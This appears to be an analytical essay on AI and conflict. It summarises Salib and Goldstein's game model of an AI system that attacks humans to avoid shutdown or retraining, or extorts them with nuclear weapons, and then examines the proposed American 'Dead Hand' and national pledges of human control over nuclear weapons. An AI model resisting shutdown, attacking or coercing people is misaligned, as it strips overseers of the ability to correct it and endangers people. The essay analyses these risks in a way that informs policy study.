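Salib and Goldstein argue that threats would do little to deter an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's, because the system already has reason to expect to be shut down. Current law allows a company to delete or retrain its AI system, and the company will want to replace a system whose goals only partly match its own.

They model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human "attack" includes shutdown and retraining.

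| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System attacks** | 1,000 each | System 5,000, humans 0 |
| **System ignores humans** | System 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. The model assumes that attacking first brings a large advantage, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit.

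A legal right not to be shut down could give an AI system a reason to obey humans rather than attack them, but only under some payoffs. In one version, humans could still make the system work for them but would have to treat it less badly. Let t be the value that this right transfers from humans to the system, and suppose a one-sided attack is worth 5,000. The system prefers obeying to attacking only if t is above 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone only if 5,000 − t is above 3,000, so t must be between 1,000 and 2,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead, t would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. The system would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much, especially if they feared its growing power.

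Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A system could, for example, supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce many small exchanges like this, but not a contract in which humans and the AI system promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. Each exchange would make both sides better off, and over time the expected gains from trade could exceed what either side would get from attacking.

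With the payoffs in the table, each side would need more than 2,000 in extra gains from trade for peace to be better than attacking a peaceful partner. At 100 a year, that would take more than twenty years. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade would make peace possible, but each side would also need to trust the other. Trade also raises L, because an attack would end the trade, and lowers x if people no longer want to shut down a useful partner.

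Salib and Goldstein's proposal fits an armed AI system less well. They have in mind systems of roughly human ability, for which a war with humanity would be risky. A system that already controlled nuclear weapons might find extortion more profitable than trade. A much more powerful system might need nothing from people, although Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could stay useful to AI systems for longer than many expect. Their model is also conjecture about systems that don't yet exist, and its payoffs are assumed.

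In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that two sides can usually find a settlement they both prefer to war, but may fail to reach it if they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. He thinks both problems are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. This could make a system's promises of peace more believable, but also its threats.

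Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how far they advance, designing systems to resemble humans, and giving AI a role in democratic institutions. Limiting capabilities looks most useful for deterrence, because a system has more to lose by attacking people if it still needs them to supply its power and repair its machines.

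## The proposal for an American Dead Hand and the pledges of human control

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, suggested that the United States might need its own automated system for nuclear retaliation. They argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack. Since then, the United States, Britain, France and China have declared that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. These declarations have little legal force, and the one between the United States and China might not rule out the system Lowther and McGiffin suggested.

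### The proposal of 2019

Lowther and McGiffin call the problem "attack-time compression". In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or faster, might arrive six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles are slower but hard to detect because they fly low and take roundabout routes. A Russian company also sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container. An enemy might use such weapons to wreck the American command system before the president could give an order.

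They considered four responses:

- The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and retaliate afterwards, for instance by moving missiles from silos to trucks and trains.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming.
- It could station its own fast missiles near an enemy's borders, so that the enemy faced the same shortage of time and agreed to negotiate.
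- It could let an AI system detect an attack, choose among responses that the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

Lowther and McGiffin admit that the first option would mean accepting many American deaths and radically changing a modernization programme expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The second and third options would make crises more dangerous. An enemy who knows that the United States will attack on the strength of an intelligence report has more reason to attack before that report arrives. Fast missiles near the enemy's borders would also cause fear, as Ellsberg expected exposed missiles in Europe to do. Lowther and McGiffin say such pressure worked in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to give up their intermediate-range land-based missiles. But NATO began stationing its missiles in 1983, so both sides faced four years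 of added danger before the treaty.

### How many minutes a president would have

In a later article, Lowther and McGiffin quote an estimate that a president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. If the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detecting and assessing it, reaching the president, sending the order and launching must together take about 20 minutes. The table shows how much time this process would leave for a decision against each weapon, and how much a faster one would leave. The 10-minute figure in the last column is invented.

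| Weapon | Flight time | Time to decide if the other steps take 20 minutes | Time to decide if they take 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missile | 15 minutes | None (5 minutes short) | 5 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 6 minutes | None (14 minutes short) | None (4 minutes short) |

On these figures, a submarine close to the American coast could have struck before the process finished even during the Cold War. Faster detection and communications would give a president some time to respond to such an attack while leaving the decision to him, but the hypersonic missile would still arrive too soon. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge this, writing that AI might help "to a small degree" but that a limit of six minutes would remain a fundamental problem.

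The six-minute figure also depends on distance. At high altitude, five times the speed of sound is about 1.5 kilometres per second, so a missile at that speed covers roughly 540 kilometres in six minutes. It would have to be launched from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near its target. Washington is exposed because it is close to the sea. The headquarters of US Strategic Command, in Nebraska, is more than 1,000 kilometres from any coast, which adds at least five minutes to the flight time.

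Automation helps less against stealthy missiles than against fast ones. If the sensors miss a missile, the computer has nothing to respond to until the first explosion. Retaliation then depends on which weapons and commanders have survived.

The roughly 400 American missiles in silos, and bombers on the ground, may be lost if nobody launches them in time. Submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later, provided that someone was alive to send the order and the message reached them. The short warning time therefore mainly endangers the president and the communications, and only partly the arsenal.

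### Manual and automatic modes

Lowther and McGiffin described their system more fully in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published on the website War on the Rocks, like the first article, about five years later. After an election, the new president would go through possible enemy first strikes with his advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show him the response he had chosen for the most similar case, but he would still have to decide. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, match the attack to the most similar case and authorise the chosen response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so.

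Announcing the American system would avoid the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove*, where nobody knew about the machine. But in automatic mode, the system would act on less evidence than Perimeter does, because it would respond to weapons still in flight, while Perimeter requires nuclear explosions.

Lowther and McGiffin propose two safeguards against false warnings. They would keep the American practice of checking infrared satellite data against radar data, a check that exposed the false warning of an attack at NORAD in 1979. They would also have several differently designed algorithms assess the same data, and would call in a person whenever their assessments differed.

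Requiring full agreement makes the system less likely to recognise a real attack. If each of three algorithms recognises 95% of real attacks and their errors are independent, all three will recognise an attack only 86% of the time. In the other 14% of attacks, the decision would pass to a person after the system had used up some of the minutes it was meant to save. If two out of three were enough, the system would recognise 99% of attacks, but it would also pass more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% each, all three would be wrong together once in a million cases, and at least two of them about 300 times as often. Algorithms that read the same satellite data would be wrong together more often, since one misleading signal could affect them all.

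Kahn's objection to the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, that no list of offences can be both useful and unambiguous, also applies to matching an attack to a list. Two missiles launched by accident, or a third country's attack during a crisis with Russia, might resemble a case for which the president had chosen heavy retaliation. He would have made that choice months or years earlier, without knowing the circumstances of the actual attack.

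The most useful part of the proposal is the peacetime rehearsal, which presidents could start under the present system, without an automatic mode. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises of the nuclear command system. A president would therefore face the decision for the first time during a real attack, which they call "on-the-job training at its worst".

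### O'Brien's objections and Lowther's reply

Luke O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denied that Russia's new weapons had changed the strategic balance. Avangard, a glide vehicle that is launched on a missile and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere, is harder to track than an ordinary warhead, but it is slower over a long route, so it gives leaders more time. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon cannot reach Nebraska and would struggle to get near Washington. Cruise missiles off the American coast are a real danger, but planners have faced it for decades. O'Brien also noted that Vladimir Putin had presented the new weapons as a way past American missile defences, which suggests that Putin was worried about Russia's ability to retaliate.

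O'Brien is persuasive about the individual weapons but less so about a combined attack, in which cyber operations and stealthy cruise missiles disable the command system before the main strike. This is the attack Lowther and McGiffin fear most. Dangers can also be serious even when they are old. O'Brien answers both points by saying that the United States can disperse its leaders and duplicate its command posts, as it did in the Cold War.

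His second objection concerns the information a machine would receive. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. O'Brien replied that both players in Go can see every stone, but an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and then attack the satellites and communication lines that carry true data. People would struggle to tell what was happening, and he saw no sign that a computer would do better.

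O'Brien did want AI to sort intelligence. In 1962 American reconnaissance photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base on the Kola Peninsula known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. If software had connected them in October, it could have made the advisers who wanted Kennedy to attack Cuba because they thought it had no warheads hesitate.

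In his reply to the critics, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther complained that they had turned the article into a straw man. He and McGiffin had offered AI as one of four possibilities and had chosen a provocative title to draw attention to a neglected subject. He argued for keeping the idea open because critics demand perfection from machines but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and in groups and have avoided disaster through layers of checks. He also argued that the limits of AI in 2019 might be overcome, as the limits of rocketry were after Kennedy promised a Moon landing.

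The second argument has held up better than O'Brien's doubts about whether AI would keep improving. But better AI does not supply missing data or make a president's old instructions fit a new situation. The first argument's comparison with fallible humans is fair, but a layered system gets its safety from checks that fail for different reasons. Automatic mode would remove the president and his advisers, the checks least likely to share a fault with the software.

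### Other ways to make retaliation survive

O'Brien preferred mobile command posts and backup communications. He also suggested restoring in-flight refueling to the president's aircraft, which would give the president some hours in a fairly safe place. The United States could also give its submarines letters of last resort, as Britain does. Each measure makes it less likely that a single strike would prevent retaliation, and none of them would launch a weapon because of a misread sensor.

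Pre-delegation would deal with the president's death directly. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Suppose a surprise attack had a 60% chance of killing the president or cutting his communications, and a successor or an authorised commander would then order retaliation 70% of the time. The overall chance of an order would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. But pre-delegation also lets more people start a war, though each of them can at least ask what has happened.

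A president can also get more time by deciding not to launch on warning. This would risk losing most of the missiles in silos, but it would allow time to learn who had attacked, with what and where. The submarines could still destroy any attacker's cities, which is enough to deter an attacker who values them, even without a machine that speeds up the response. The case for speed is stronger if the aim is to destroy enemy weapons before they are fired, or to save the land-based missiles for their own sake.

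### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly chosen to promise human control. The table compares the main commitments.

| Commitment | Operative words | Who accepted it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power statement, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | United States, Britain, France | Political declaration |
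| Statement of 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | United States, China | Informal understanding |
| US defence authorization act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons | United States | Statement of policy in a law |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | 118 states | Not binding |

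The three Western powers made their promise in a paper for the 2022 conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear powers have agreed to negotiate on disarmament. The promise covers the information that leads to a decision as well as the decision itself. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) attributes this wording only to France and Britain, and mentions the United States only for its narrower statement with China. Other governments can therefore rely less on the American promise than before, though the omission doesn't prove that Washington has dropped it.

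President Biden and Xi Jinping issued the 2024 statement two months before Biden left office. Schwartz and Horowitz, writing in August 2026, treated it as still standing but stressed that it was informal. They want more of the nuclear powers to sign a legally binding agreement and each signatory to write the commitment into its own law.

American law only partly secures human control over nuclear weapons. The defence act sets out a policy, which Congress can change in any later year. A bipartisan bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by forbidding the government to spend money on launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

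The UN vote is the best guide to what the nuclear powers would not accept. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution "demands" human control, although the Assembly cannot impose it, and urges the nuclear powers to publish doctrines stating that their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

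Britain and France thus voted against a text that took note of their own promise. They may have objected to other parts of it, since it begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use and extends oversight to the whole command system. The best-known American explanation concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the United States also opposed. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Michael Klare (2025) quotes the American delegation's warning against a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. A government can hold that view and still intend to keep people in charge of its own weapons.

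Diplomacy since then has produced meetings but no new commitment from the nuclear powers. Under the companion resolution, governments and private organisations met in Geneva in June 2026 for the first UN gathering on military AI, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as an informal exchange. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. It was the third consecutive review to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022, and left members with no agreed text on AI or any other subject. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all nuclear arsenals. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

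Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined neither the 2022 statement nor the 2024 one. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but a president could authorise Perimeter in advance without violating it. North Korea's 2022 law orders automatic retaliation. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the UN resolution a cautious step and attributes its limits to rivalry and uneven commitments.

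### What human control leaves open

These promises differ in how clearly they rule out automatic mode. Lowther and McGiffin maintain that their system would give AI no authority to decide, because the president would have chosen every response himself. By that reasoning, a government could switch the system on and still claim to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Automatic mode is harder to reconcile with the 2022 wording, since no person would take part in assessing the attack. The American defence act might allow the system if crews still had to turn keys on the computer's command. Only the UN resolution, which the nuclear powers didn't vote for, clearly excludes it.

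A government can also technically keep its pledge of human control while letting AI do most of the work leading up to the decision. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as uses that could affect how leaders see a threat and what options they think they have. The organization doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events until people have to rely on it to keep pace.

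Some of these uses would make nuclear war less likely. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Rana Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor from its odd readings. Banning AI from warning systems would mean losing these benefits.

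The risk is greater when software combines many sources and interprets them for officers. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence, and find connections that analysts might miss. A machine can learn to recognise a launch, but whether the launch is an attack depends on politics and intentions, and Agahi warns that AI may lack that context. She also cites the use of AI to choose targets during the 2026 war with Iran, and the strike on an elementary school in Minab that killed more than 150 people, as a lesson about acting on intelligence without checking it properly. Officers who receive a nuclear warning have only minutes to check it, while those planning a conventional strike often have hours to check their intelligence.

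The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although efforts continued to use AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack. Nuclear and non-nuclear uses may not stay separate, because the same intelligence systems can serve a conventional war and a nuclear crisis. AI can therefore enter nuclear decisions without anybody having approved it for that purpose.

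Automation bias can then reduce the person in the loop to someone who confirms the computer's output. Exercises could show whether this has happened. Organisers could put a warning crew through 100 drills and secretly make 20 of the alarms false, with clues that a careful officer could find. A crew that rejects 18 of the false alarms is exercising control, but a crew that rejects only one is not, even though a person has pressed the button every time. None of the present pledges requires such a test.

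### Why nobody can verify the promise

For decades, states have verified missile limits by counting missiles from satellites and during inspections. A pledge of human control is harder to verify because software can't be counted this way. Inspectors could confirm that a manual switch stood between the warning computer and the launch system on the day they visited, but the inspected state could install an update or a second connection after they left. To rule that out, inspectors would need continuing access to the most secret part of a nuclear force, and what they learned could help an enemy attack it.

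Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expect that compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. They still favour a ban because a government that broke a formal public promise would face worse consequences if anybody found out. As the long argument over Perimeter shows, defectors, intercepted messages and careless officials sometimes reveal such secrets but provide little certainty.

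A pledge is easier to enforce against a government that automates to make a threat more believable than against one that fears a surprise attack. A government making a threat, like Russia in the survey experiment, has to tell its enemy about the automation, so it would be breaking its pledge in public and no inspector would be needed. The Soviet Union automated parts of Perimeter to reassure its own leaders, and a government with that aim doesn't have to tell anyone else.

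### Fail-safe reviews and operational rules

Proposals made in the autumn of 2026 are based on the view that the general principle is not enough. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn it into "operational safeguards". The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts more weight on what each nuclear power can do alone. It wants all of them to hold regular, independent and comprehensive fail-safe reviews of how nuclear weapons and the systems around them might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

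An American commission carried out such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as their designers intended, that people made the important judgements, and that engineers could test a technology adequately before using it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks AI may have made all three assumptions unsafe. Commercial firms are also changing the technology quickly and outside direct government control, so a review might soon be out of date.

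A useful review would first list every place where AI affects what a leader sees or hears in a crisis, including systems the armed forces bought for other purposes. It could then examine what happens when each system is wrong, and whether the officers who use it have another source to check. Few people are qualified to do this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that those who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officers and officials don't understand advanced AI.

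Reviews avoid the problem of verification because a government conducts them for its own benefit. No country wants to start a nuclear war by mistake, and a country doesn't need a rival's consent to fix a faulty system. But because the reviews are internal, their results are secret and do little to reassure an enemy who fears that the other side's computers might launch. A government that has deliberately automated its forces can also exclude that decision from the review.

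### Whether the pledges remove the incentive to automate

The pledges state an intention and make it somewhat harder to change, but they do not address the reasons for automating. Schwartz and Horowitz name three: fear that an enemy will kill the leadership, fear that AI will make conventional wars too fast to survive, and the temptation to use nuclear threats when a conventional war is going badly.

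A pledge of human control could restrain a government in peacetime but fail in a crisis, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a government would suffer a loss of 20 if caught breaking its pledge, and has a 30% chance of being caught. Its expected loss from cheating is 6. If automation is worth only 2 to it in peacetime, it keeps the pledge. In a crisis, when its leaders expect an attempt to kill them, automation might be worth 50, and the pledge would no longer restrain them. If the government trusted its submarines and command posts to survive, automation might be worth only 5 even in the crisis, and it would still keep the pledge.

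Schwartz and Horowitz likewise think stronger second-strike forces are the surest protection, but only for governments that would automate for defence. Better submarines would not remove the temptation to automate for an aggressor who wants to coerce others. Stronger forces can also alarm a rival, who may see the new missiles but not the restraint they are supposed to make possible.

The countries most vulnerable to a decapitation strike have made the weakest pledges of human control. The United States, Britain and France keep missile submarines at sea and can afford to wait after a doubtful warning, so they give up little by keeping humans in control. North Korea has a small arsenal, weak early warning and a ruler whom its enemies openly plan to kill in a war. It voted against the UN resolution, and its own law conflicts with such a pledge.
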